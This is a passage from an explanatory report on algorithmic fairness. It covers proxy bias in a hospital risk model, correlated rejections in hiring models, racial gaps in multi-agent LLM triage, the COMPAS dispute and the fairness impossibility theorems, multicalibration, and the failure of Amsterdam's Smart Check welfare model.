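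For that experiment, the researchers trained one new model to predict costs and another to predict chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the cost model and 26.7% under the health model. The health model's highest-risk group accounted for a modestly smaller share of all costs, 12.1% compared with 16.5%, so a hospital that mainly wanted to find expensive patients would have found fewer of them.

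Human review corrected little of the bias. Doctors could consider patients for the programme from the 55th percentile upwards, and 19.2% of those who enrolled were Black. Enrolling patients at random within each score level, at the same rates, would have made that share 18.3%, while choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level would have made it 26.9%.

The same weakness can affect a hiring tool that learns from supervisors' ratings. If supervisors underrate one group and the auditor also uses their ratings as the right answers, a tool that reproduces those ratings exactly will look perfectly accurate for everyone.

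Since 2019, much of the effort in medicine has gone into moving away from tools that use a patient's race, and a growing number of specialties and institutions have done so, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). That would not have helped here, because race was never an input. Ragnedda and Ruiu address the problem more directly by proposing that auditors name every substitute measure and explain why it represents the real goal.

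Oversight still seems to lag behind the use of AI. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (November 2026), Runquist wrote that health systems were adopting AI faster than the governance needed to detect inequity, and that the US was narrowing its federal requirements. Runquist urges health system leaders to check tools for equity before buying them and to demand transparency from vendors. The advice includes criteria for when to keep race or ancestry in a model, since removing them isn't always right.

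### Testing parts separately

Testing models one at a time can miss harm that arises when several models assess the same person. At pymetrics, 42 models served more than one company, so an applicant rejected by one company could get an automatic rejection from another using the same model. Different models also tended to reject the same people. Of applicants who tried for ten positions, 4% received no recommendations, more than Bommasani and colleagues would expect if the decisions were independent.

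In a simulation, applicants had to be screened by 25 models before the risk of rejection by all of them fell below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough. This gap could occur even if every position had an impact ratio of 1, because the ratio compares selection rates between groups and doesn't track what happens to each person across positions.

Models can also influence one another directly. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested teams of five AI agents that decide together how urgently an emergency patient needs care. They took 120 real cases and wrote versions that differed only in the patient's stated race. Each agent answered alone, then revised its answer over two rounds after seeing answers from some of the others. A final step combined the five answers. The researchers tried five models and four arrangements that determined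 which agents saw whose answers, making 20 combinations.

In all 20, the Black version of a patient received more urgent triage (priority for treatment) on average than the white version. The gaps were small, between 0.019 and 0.069 of a level on a five-level scale, so the white version was slightly more likely to wait in this experiment. Wang and colleagues add that needless urgency can also harm patients by leading to unnecessary tests and admissions.

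Comparing accuracy by race would not have revealed a problem. In 60 cases with a triage level on record, each model's average error differed by at most 0.034 of a level between the Black and white versions. The models tended to rate patients as less urgent than the hospital had, so rating the Black version as more urgent could even make those answers slightly more accurate. Gaps this small would also be hard to detect with only 60 cases.

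Wang and colleagues argue that auditors can approve every model separately and still end up with a biased team of agents. Their results for race only partly support this. Changing the patient's race altered the agents' independent answers in 6.2% to 10.6% of comparisons, usually towards more urgent care when the patient was Black. An auditor who tested single models with paired cases would therefore have found the bias, but could not have predicted how large it would be in a team. When each agent saw only the previous agent's answer, the racial gap grew from 0.033 to 0.064 for the Qwen3 model but shrank from 0.086 to 0.053 for Mistral.

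The result for sex fits their argument better. When the Qwen3 agents answered alone, their requests for scans showed no gap between men and women. When they communicated through a central agent, the first round of discussion changed the gap in ten cases, each time towards more scans for men. The team's final decisions showed no gap, so an auditor who checked only the initial answers and the final decisions would have missed it. However, a bias that disappears before the final decision probably does patients little harm. The researchers also call this part of the analysis exploratory.

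Removing race from the text used in the final step had little effect, changing the gap by about 0.02 at most, because the agents' earlier answers already reflected the patient's race. Telling every agent to set stereotypes aside widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Giving all the agents a description without race removes the gap in this experiment, but real medical records may contain other clues to a patient's race. The experiment used fairly small models that anyone can download and cases from one emergency-department source, so the results may not apply to the products hospitals buy.

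The researchers recommend running the whole system on matched versions of the same patient and comparing the final decisions. This is a good test when a group appears as a word in the text. It would not work on pymetrics, whose models receive measurements of how someone plays a game, so there is no word to change.

### When nobody recorded the group

An auditor of such a system has to know which applicants belong to which group. Race was missing for 59.83% of pymetrics applicants, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may collect it. In Barcelona, 24.0% of records did not list gender and 14.5% did not list country of origin.

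Bommasani and colleagues used only the race that applicants had reported. They expect that they undercounted adverse impact, because they missed affected people who had not stated their race and could not test positions with too few answers. The percentages could be too high or too low, because employers that did not collect race may have had more or less adverse impact than the others, and the data cannot show which.

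Missing demographic answers are most misleading when selected and rejected applicants answer at different rates. Suppose a tool selects 50% of group A but only 70 of the 200 applicants in group B, which gives a rate of 35% and an impact ratio of 0.7. If 60% of the selected applicants in group B state their group but only 40% of the rejected ones do, the auditor will see 42 selected and 52 rejected, an apparent selection rate of 45%. If group A's answers don't depend on the outcome, the ratio appears to be 0.89 and the tool passes. pymetrics asked for demographic details at the end of its assessment, presumably before applicants knew the result, so this distortion is less likely there.

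An auditor can try to fill the gaps by inferring people's groups from other information, such as names and addresses. If the mistakes have nothing to do with who gets selected, they make a disparity look smaller. Suppose the true selection rates are again 50% and 35%, and that 90% of the people the auditor labels as group A and 70% of those labelled as group B really belong there:

apparent rate for group A = 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 35% = 48.5%

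apparent rate for group B = 0.7 × 35% + 0.3 × 50% = 39.5%

apparent impact ratio = 39.5 / 48.5 ≈ 0.81

The tool would pass even though the true ratio is 0.7. Inference can also exaggerate a gap. If employers react to distinctively Black names, the people whose race is easiest to infer are also the most likely to be rejected. An auditor can check the guesses against a sample of people whose group is known, much as Li and colleagues did with medical images, so inference works best as a supplement to people's own answers. Bommasani and colleagues didn't try to infer anyone's group, and their data contained no names.

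Inferring that someone is gay, disabled or Muslim is also intrusive, because it may expose something the person chose not to reveal. Barcelona Activa's data contained only 285 entries for people recorded as non-binary or "other", and Galdón-Clavell suggests that some candidates may not have disclosed their gender for fear of discrimination. Those who were recorded had reason to fear it, since analysts shortlisted 3.51% of them compared with 11.89% of men, though the group is too small for a precise estimate.

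Privacy law also gives organisations reason to be cautious. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits using data about ethnic origin, health, religion or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Consent is hard to rely on in hiring because applicants may feel they can't refuse. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, added a narrow exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems. Sex and age are not on the restricted list, so these rules are a weaker excuse for missing data on either.

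Some companies may also prefer not to know whether their systems disadvantage a group. In the US, evidence of adverse impact can lead to an investigation, and a company that never records race will rarely produce such evidence. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage employers from collecting demographic data and vendors from sharing it.

Leaving race out of the records protects people if the data leak, but it doesn't make a system treat them equally. Neither the hospital algorithm nor the pymetrics games used race as an input. The pymetrics study shows that researchers can work with such data under reasonable safeguards. Its researchers received anonymous identifiers instead of names, had to encrypt the data and delete them afterwards, and were not allowed to try to identify anyone. The company could remove confidential business information from the paper before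 publication, but it could not block the findings.

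## Can one system be equally accurate and equally fair for every group?

Even people with the same complete records can disagree about whether a system is fair. The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, its developer, replied that it was fair. Both sides had their figures right, and no imperfect tool could have fully met both sides' standards of fairness.

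### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica used records from Broward County, Florida. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) reanalysed them for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants and described what each side had measured.

ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled Black defendants low risk about half as often as white defendants. COMPAS therefore had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants and a lower false negative rate, which is the share of people with the predicted outcome whom a tool misses.

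Northpointe showed that about the same share of the people COMPAS labelled high risk reoffended in each group. This share is the tool's precision. If 70% of a tool's flags are right, its precision is 70% and its false discovery rate is 30%.

Some critics also thought ProPublica had set the threshold for "high risk" too low, at a score of 4, and preferred 7. Chouldechova found a large imbalance in the error rates at 7 too. More recently, Vadlamani and colleagues confirmed both sides' claims using a single auditing tool.

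### Why the error rates differed

Chouldechova explained the conflict with an equation that links the four quantities. Take N people with a base rate of p. If the tool's false negative rate is FNR, it correctly flags this many:

true positives = N × p × (1 − FNR)

If its precision is PPV (for "positive predictive value"), the wrong flags are in proportion to the right ones:

false positives = true positives × (1 − PPV) / PPV

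Dividing the false positives by the N × (1 − p) people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Here is an invented example with 1,000 people in each group.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
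| Reoffend, and the tool flags them | 350 | 140 |
| Reoffend, but the tool misses them (false negative rate) | 150 (30%) | 60 (30%) |
| Don't reoffend, but the tool flags them | 150 | 60 |
| Precision | 350 of 500 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| False positive rate | 150 of 500 (30%) | 60 of 800 (7.5%) |

An innocent person in group 1 is four times as likely to get a high-risk label as one in group 2, although the label is equally reliable in both groups. The developer could lower group 1's false positive rate to 7.5% and keep precision at 70%, but the tool would then catch only 17.5% of the reoffenders in group 1, compared with 70% in group 2. The developer could instead raise group 2's false positive rate to 30% to match group 1's. If the tool still caught 70% of group 2's reoffenders, its precision there would fall to 37%.

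In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and false negative rates were the same for both groups, the equation would give Black defendants a false positive rate 1.63 times that of white defendants. The real gap was wider, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended. Equal precision therefore made some imbalance in error rates unavoidable, but it didn't determine the size of each gap.

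### The theorem about scores

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for risk scores themselves, with no cut-off between high and low risk. They considered three conditions. Calibration within groups requires scores to match actual rates in each group, so that, for example, 30% of the people given a 30% risk have the outcome. Balance for the positive class requires people who have the outcome to get the same average score in both groups. Balance for the negative class requires the same for people who don't have it.

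A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose people who reoffend have an average score of x in both groups, and people who don't have an average of y. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate:

p = p × x + (1 − p) × y

p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x)

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 1 and y = 0. With x = 0.7 and y = 0.3, the average score is 50% in a group where half the people reoffend, which matches the true rate. In a group where 20% reoffend, the average score is 38%, nearly double the true rate.

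Nothing in the proof depends on how anyone produced the scores, so a judge who estimates risks without a computer faces the same limit.

Unequal error rates don't always mean that somebody was treated badly. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts, a year ahead, an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and 20% in another. It then rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts were excellent, yet the sunny days had been given an 80% chance of rain in the first city and only 20% in the second, because nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny.

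The comparison with defendants is imperfect, because a rain gauge measures rain more reliably than a criminal record measures crime. Kleinberg and colleagues define reoffending as a future arrest. If police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and a calibrated score will reproduce that part too.

Conflicts of this kind are older than machine learning. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers showed that several definitions of a fair educational or employment test could not all hold at once, according to *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026). The paper gives a general version of this result for groups with unequal base rates. A useful but imperfect score can't satisfy any two of these conditions at once: the same distribution of scores in both groups, the same error rates at every cut-off, and the same meaning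 for each score. An employer who insists on equal selection rates at every cut-off therefore has to give up the other two conditions.

Matsui Smola and Smola also prove that passing a finite checklist of fairness criteria cannot establish that a system is fair, even when the groups have equal base rates. As long as the two groups' data differ, the system violates some criterion that isn't on the list. Some of these violations may be harmless, because any difference in the data counts. For example, if members of one group live further from the office, that is a violation whether or not distance affects anyone's chances.

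### How much equality is possible?

These theorems rule out exact equality on all the measures of fairness at once. They do not show that improving one measure must make another worse, as people sometimes conclude. In the earlier hiring example, the base rates were 50% and 40%. Suppose the developer obtains better information about group B, and the tool now recommends 70 of its 80 suited applicants instead of 48, and 8 of its 120 unsuited applicants instead of 12.

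| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suited applicants rejected | 5% | 40% | 12.5% |
| Unsuited applicants recommended | 5% | 10% | 6.7% |
| Recommendations that were wrong | 5% | 20% | 10.3% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 30% | 39% |

Every gap has narrowed, and the impact ratio has risen from 0.6 to 0.78, without any change for group A. The gaps can't all reach zero unless the tool becomes perfect, but the developer was far from having to make one measure worse to improve another.

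Small gaps between groups may also be acceptable. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for cases where a developer tolerates a difference of a few percentage points on each measure. By this formula, if two groups' base rates are 20 points apart and the tolerance is 5 points, a tool can have roughly equal false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy for both groups as long as its two error rates are within 50 points of each other, which would be true of many useful tools.

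Equal precision is harder to combine with equal error rates, but it is sometimes possible. At the base rates in the COMPAS data, a hypothetical tool could keep all three measures within 5 percentage points for Black and white defendants: precision of 80% and 75%, false negative rates of 35% and 30%, and false positive rates of 17% and 15%, respectively. It may not be possible to predict reoffending that accurately.

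Bell and colleagues then looked at real datasets. For each one, they asked whether a model could select a given share of people, with 30% of the selections wrong, and still have roughly equal error rates and precision across groups. These are some of their results:

| Outcome | Groups | Base rates | Share of people a model could select |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, New York | Four racial categories | 42% to 50% | Any share tested |
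| Maths exam, Ukraine | Rural, urban | 40%, 28% | 5% to 90% |
| Diabetes, Bangladesh | Women, men | 90%, 45% | 5% to 10% |
| German exam, Ukraine | Rural, urban | 27%, 9% | None |
| Ukrainian exam, Ukraine | Female, male | 4%, 11% | None |

The gap in the last row is only 6 points, but one group's base rate is more than double the other's, so a gap that looks small can be a serious obstacle when the outcome is rare.

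These results overstate what a developer can build. The researchers' program had data on everyone's true outcome and searched for a suitable set of people to select. Finding such a set shows that it is mathematically possible, but a real model has to select people without data on their outcomes.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which the situation must get closer to equal base rates or perfect prediction as the permitted differences shrink towards zero. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) likewise found that the conflict eases smoothly as the requirements loosen. So Anthis and colleagues go too far when they write that such combinations are unachievable in the real world "even to an approximation". Whether a system can approximately meet the requirements depends on the base rates, the quality of the predictions and the size of the tolerance.

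### Groups with poorer information

Equal base rates don't guarantee a fair and useful system either. Kleinberg and colleagues show that equal base rates make all three conditions possible, but their example is a tool that gives everyone the same score. A more informative tool may still work better for one group because the developer has better information about that group.

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) divide a gap in error rates between groups into three parts, each with its own remedy. The model may have learned from too few members of a group, in which case the developer needs data on more of them. The type of model may suit one group's data better than another's, in which case a more flexible model may help. The third part, which they call noise, arises when the recorded facts are less informative about one group, and the developer then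 has to measure something new.

A developer can tell whether a model's errors for a group come from too few people in the data or from noise by training on increasing amounts of data and watching the error rate. Suppose the error rate for a group is 30% with 1,000 training cases, 20% with 4,000 and 15% with 16,000. The improvement halves each time, so if this pattern continues, the rate will approach 10%, and it makes sense to keep collecting data. If the rates are instead 30%, 26% and 24%, the same pattern leads to about 22%, and more records of the same kind will do little. Real error rates fall less regularly, and Chen and colleagues warn that the final level is often hard to estimate.

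Researchers have also proved that if the noise in the data differs between groups, even the best possible predictor will have unequal error rates. Suppose it is correct for 90% of group A and 75% of group B. Without new information, the developer can equalise these figures only by making the predictions for group A less accurate.

In the researchers' study of intensive-care records, accuracy in predicting which cancer patients would die varied by as much as 20% between groups. They suggest looking for clusters of patients where the accuracy gap is widest, to find out what extra information to collect. Their analysis does not cover biased records, such as the hospital costs that understated Black patients' needs.

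### Levelling down

Making a system worse for one group to match another is called "levelling down". Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell explain it in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases in Black patients than in white ones.

Suppose 1,000 patients of each race will develop cancer, and the system identifies 900 of the white patients and 700 of the Black patients. The developer lowers the threshold for flagging Black patients, and the system then identifies 800 of them but raises more false alarms. Lowering the threshold further would produce too many. The developer can still close the gap by raising the threshold for white patients until the system identifies only 800 of them too. The detection rates are then equal, but the system misses another 100 cancers and no Black patient benefits from this change.

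Software can automatically make a model worse for the better-served group, though no sensible doctor would ask for that. Many methods search for the most accurate model that has equal rates across groups. Reversing the predictions the model is least sure about changes a rate with the smallest loss of accuracy. Moving both groups towards the middle therefore loses less accuracy than raising the worse-served group all the way.

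Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, with small changes to the Fairlearn code. In both, the gap between groups closed partly because results got worse for the better-served group. They also cite a study by Zietlow and colleagues of image-recognition systems, in which most fairness methods reduced the share of true cases the systems found in every group.

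Reporting only the gap between groups will hide this, so developers should publish each group's own rate before and after the change. Mittelstadt and colleagues also propose setting a minimum rate for every group, such as finding at least 85% of cancers, instead of requiring equal rates. To meet that minimum, the system will usually raise more false alarms.

The objection to levelling down applies only to losses that help nobody. If an employer has 100 interviews to offer, giving more to one group means giving fewer to others, so a better-served group's loss is not levelling down in this sense because another group gains interviews.

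### Choosing a measure that fits the harm

When the measures conflict, one can ask how each kind of mistake affects people. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which a high-risk label leads to a longer sentence. Suppose the label adds 12 months and the false positive rates are 30% in group 1 and 7.5% in group 2, as in the example above. People who would not have reoffended would then serve an average of 3.6 extra months in group 1 and 0.9 in group 2. Someone who worries about undeserved punishment has good reason to compare the groups by false positive rate, as ProPublica did.

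The appropriate measure of fairness may change when the same score is used in another setting. Some US federal courts use a risk tool to decide who gets support after a conviction. If a high score brings help, the false negative rate matters more, because people who needed help and got a low score have the most reason to complain.

There is also a practical reason to want calibration. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a 40% score means a higher risk for one race than for another, an official has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently because of their race.

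Developers can't determine mathematically which harm is worse. Amsterdam looked at wrongful flags in its welfare model, a suitable measure because the system's mistakes expose innocent people to investigation. Choosing the measure before seeing the results prevents anyone from picking the most flattering one. Vadlamani and colleagues draw a similar lesson from COMPAS, where analysts reached opposite conclusions because they had no agreed standard.

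### Multicalibration

Ordinary calibration alone is weak protection. Suppose 40% of a disadvantaged group repay their loans, with rates of 60% among those with steady jobs and 20% among the others. A lender who gives every member a 40% score is calibrated for the group as a whole. But people with steady jobs get a lower score than they deserve and may not get a loan.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration to prevent this. A predictor is multicalibrated if it is calibrated, within a small margin, for every group in a large collection chosen in advance. The groups can overlap and can combine characteristics such as ethnicity and employment. If the collection includes "members of the disadvantaged group with steady jobs", the lender can no longer give them all a score of 40%.

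A training procedure can start with any predictor and look for a group in which people with a certain score do better or worse than that score would predict. It adjusts their scores and searches again until it finds no error larger than a set margin. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that a developer can do this with essentially no loss of overall accuracy, which is unusual for a fairness method.

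Adding groups to the collection requires little extra data. In the simplest version of their result, the sample needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from 1,024 groups to 59,048 takes about 60% more data. Small groups require much more data. In the same version, halving the size of the smallest group multiplies the upper limit on the sample needed by 64, although the researchers also found better methods. In the worst case, finding miscalibrated groups is as hard as finding the mistreated subgroups that Kearns and colleagues studied.

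Multicalibration guarantees that scores match actual outcome rates in each group in the collection. It doesn't equalise selection rates or, as the two cities show, error rates. It also can't protect groups that nobody can identify from the data, or fix unfairly recorded outcomes.

### Picking among equally accurate models

Developers can sometimes reduce a disparity by training the model again. Because of underspecification, the new model may be about as accurate as the old one but select different people. Developers can retrain several times and keep the model with the smallest disparity.

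Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, searched for less discriminatory models using public data on incomes, employment and mortgages. They trained 5,000 models for each combination of data sample and model type. The gap in selection rates between groups often varied by about 20% from one model to another, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. In most cases, picking the model with the smallest gap reduced accuracy very little. The main exception was one type of model for mortgages, where it could lower accuracy by about 5%.

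A developer could keep retraining forever, so the researchers worked out when to stop. Suppose the best model so far has a gap of 4 percentage points, and the results show that the next model has at most a 5% chance of beating it. The gap can't fall below zero, so the expected improvement is at most 5% of 4 points, or 0.2 points. If that isn't worth the cost of training another model, the developer can stop and show a court why. In every experiment, the true gain from each further model had fallen to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models.

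Training cost about $0.00004 per model, so expense would be a poor reason not to train more models at this scale. But the samples had only 3,000 records, and Hays and colleagues expect less variation among the models that lenders train on much larger datasets, which also cost more to retrain. The smallest measured gap may also be partly due to chance, so the developer should check the chosen model on new data.

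US law has given companies a reason to search for less discriminatory algorithms. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a company may be liable for a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group if it refuses a less discriminatory alternative that serves its business as well. Courts have differed on how effective the alternative must be. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) notes that some have required it to be "equally effective", while the EEOC has suggested "comparably effective".

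Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, argue that a purely numerical definition of the term won't work and that the law needs a standard of reasonableness. One problem is that someone who already knows which borrowers repaid can write a rule that fits those borrowers perfectly and has a smaller disparity, but is useless for new applicants. A fair comparison therefore needs data that wasn't used to write the rule.

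The legal pressure has recently weakened, especially in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the disparate-impact test from its equal-credit rules, effective 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. In August, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers have since sued over the lending rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from their lawyers. Lenders can still look for less discriminatory models voluntarily.

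### What equality could mean for a general-purpose model

All these methods need defined groups and a way to judge whether an answer was right. A general-purpose model has neither until someone uses it for a particular task. Anthis and colleagues give several other reasons why the usual definitions of fairness don't apply to such models.

Developers of a lending model can at least leave sex out of the inputs, even if other inputs reveal it, but language models learn from text that is full of such information. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Alice, who grew up in Portugal and so had an easy time on a trip to South America. Without "Portugal", readers can no longer guess that she visited Brazil and spoke the language. Models can also infer what people don't state. The researchers cite a study in which ChatGPT, Claude and other models easily guessed personal characteristics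 from Reddit profiles.

A correction that helps with one task can cause harm in another. Sex should make no difference to a loan decision but can be essential to medical advice. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced images of people of varied race and gender even when users asked for historical soldiers and politicians who had almost all been white men, though more variety might have been welcome in pictures of present-day doctors.

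Bias tests for language models often check something narrow, such as whether a model gives men and women the same yes-or-no advice. Passing such a test is useful evidence about that question, but Anthis and colleagues argue that it doesn't establish fairness in any of the stricter senses.

Unlike Kleinberg and colleagues, who proved a theorem, they didn't develop their "impossibility" claim mathematically. They accept that someone may devise a new framework that avoids the problems, and they leave open how far a model could partly satisfy the existing measures.

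Matsui Smola and Smola have since given a partial answer for one approach, removing information about groups from a model's internal representation of people. When base rates differ, removing all of this information, both overall and among people with the same outcome, also removes everything that helps predict the outcome. Removing some of it can leave a useful model, but the trade-off gets worse as the difference in base rates grows. The proof covers yes-or-no outcomes, so it applies to a chatbot that screens loan applicants but not to one that writes lesson plans.

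Anthis and colleagues recommend evaluating models in specific contexts, which is fairly simple for some tasks. A developer could ask a chatbot the same 1,000 questions about medicines in English and in Welsh and count the wrong answers. The correct answers are the same in both languages, so the base rates are equal and the impossibility theorems don't rule out equal performance. If the chatbot gets 2% wrong in English and 6% in Welsh, the likely problem is too little Welsh training text. The developer can work on that without making the English answers worse.

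The test would still miss differences in what people ask. Welsh speakers might have more questions about local health services, for example, and the chatbot might answer those badly. To find out, testers need to know how people use the model, and Anthis and colleagues want developers to share that information.

There are too many combinations of task and group to test by hand, so the researchers suggest using AI models to simulate users and grade the answers. But a model that reads Welsh poorly might miss mistakes in Welsh answers.

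## Does fairness measured before release last after it?

A developer whose system met a chosen measure of fairness in testing knows how it treats the people in the test data. After release, the system handles other people, often in another place or a later year. Distribution shift can then create a gap between groups even if nobody has changed the model.

### How a gap opens

The simplest reason fairness may not last is a change in the mix of people. Suppose a model that reads scans is right about 95% of patients under 65 and 80% of older ones, whatever their sex. At one hospital, a fifth of the men and a fifth of the women are over 65, so the model is right about 92% of each sex. At another, a fifth of the men but three-fifths of the women are over 65, so accuracy is still 92% for men but only 86% for women, even though it hasn't changed within either age group. Using a tool developed for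 adults on children is a more extreme case. AuntMinnieEurope's *Review highlights opportunities and risks of AI in pediatric imaging* covers a review that warns radiologists not to assume that such tools will work safely in children.

The link between features and outcomes can also change. Suppose a welfare model flags applications for possible errors when the applicant has had several recent addresses, as 10% of honest applicants of every age have. Then rents rise, and young people start moving between short lets. If 30% of honest young applicants now have several recent addresses, the model wrongly flags them three times as often as before, while the rate for other applicants stays the same.

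Finally, a system's own decisions can change the data that developers later learn from. For example, two groups of 1,000 people might each have errors in 10% of their applications. A model that is no better than chance at finding errors sends 200 people from the first group and 400 from the second to investigators, who find 20 errors and 40 errors. If a developer retrains on these records and counts everyone else as error-free, the second group will appear to make twice as many errors, and the next model will probably send even more of its members to investigators. Investigating a random sample of applicants prevents this, because it lets developers estimate each group's true error rate.

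These changes often happen together. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) give the example of a new medical device that produces different images and is easier to get for some groups, which may be healthier or sicker than average. They also list conditions under which a gap between groups doesn't change. A gap in selection rates stays the same if the model's inputs keep the same distribution within each group. A gap in false positive rates stays the same if the inputs keep the same distribution among people in each group who have the same true outcome. So if a disease becomes more common but looks the same on a scan, the false positive rates shouldn't change, but the false discovery rates will fall because a larger share of the flags will be right.

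### Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare model, Smart Check, is a rare case in which outsiders could follow a fairness repair from the first test to live use. The city began designing it in 2019 to take over caseworkers' first look at applications and pick out those worth investigating. An investigator can demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes, and more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of its investigations.

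The model scored each application on 15 features, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. It flagged every application that scored above 0.56. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnic background. They also chose a type of model that lets staff see how each feature affects a score.

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had referred most of the people in those investigations because something looked wrong, so more than half of the cases were labeled "investigation worthy". In ordinary work, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

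The difference between 50% and 7% has a large effect on what a score means. If half the training cases are investigation-worthy, a well-calibrated score of 0.56 means a 56% chance. Suppose only 7% of real applications are investigation-worthy, but those applications look just like the ones in the training data:

odds in training = 0.56 / 0.44 ≈ 1.27

odds in use = 1.27 × (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.096

chance in use = 0.096 / 1.096 ≈ 9%

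The city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94 to flag only applications with at least a 56% chance. This estimate is rough because the 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, and the true share may be higher.

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it measured fairness by the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. This measure is also practical, because staff need to check only the flagged applications, whereas calculating a false positive rate requires knowing the correct result for every applicant.

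When the city tested the first model in May 2022, it found the bias against migrants described earlier. The model also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. Lighthouse Reports published four measures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| Measure, first model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of applicants wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
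| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model looks worse for non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and better on the last. An honest non-Dutch applicant was far more likely to be investigated than an honest Dutch one, yet a flag on a non-Dutch applicant was more often correct. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data and 47% of the Dutch ones warranted investigation. When base rates differ this much, no imperfect model can equalise all four measures. The base rates may also be biased, since they come from the judgment of city staff.

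The city then reweighted its training data. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants with a non-Western nationality were investigation-worthy in the data, and 40 of 100 with a Western one. Training can count each of the 60 as 0.83 of a case and each of the other 40 non-Western applicants as 1.25 cases, which makes 50 of each. Swapping the weights for Western applicants gives the same even split. Using the number of addresses, or any other feature, as a stand-in for nationality then doesn't make the model more accurate on the reweighted data.

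After the reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests also suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city told the public in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost every sensitive characteristic.

But the repair substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and people without children. The city had not examined the second gap. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that reweighting by nationality could still leave migrant women worse off. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had already persuaded the city to drop age as an input, but wanted the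 whole experiment stopped.

### The 2023 pilot

In mid-2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. In most comparisons, the bias had reversed. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than those of caseworkers.

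Some of the team wanted another 12 months to test and refine the model. But Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he had stopped the pilot. The city shelved the whole project in the autumn of 2024, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, which put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

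Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers. According to the city's own analysis, they too had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, so going back may not have made screening fairer.

### Why did the bias move?

Nobody has established the reason. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low. That fits the calculation above and would explain the extra investigations, which a higher threshold could have prevented, but it doesn't explain why the bias changed direction.

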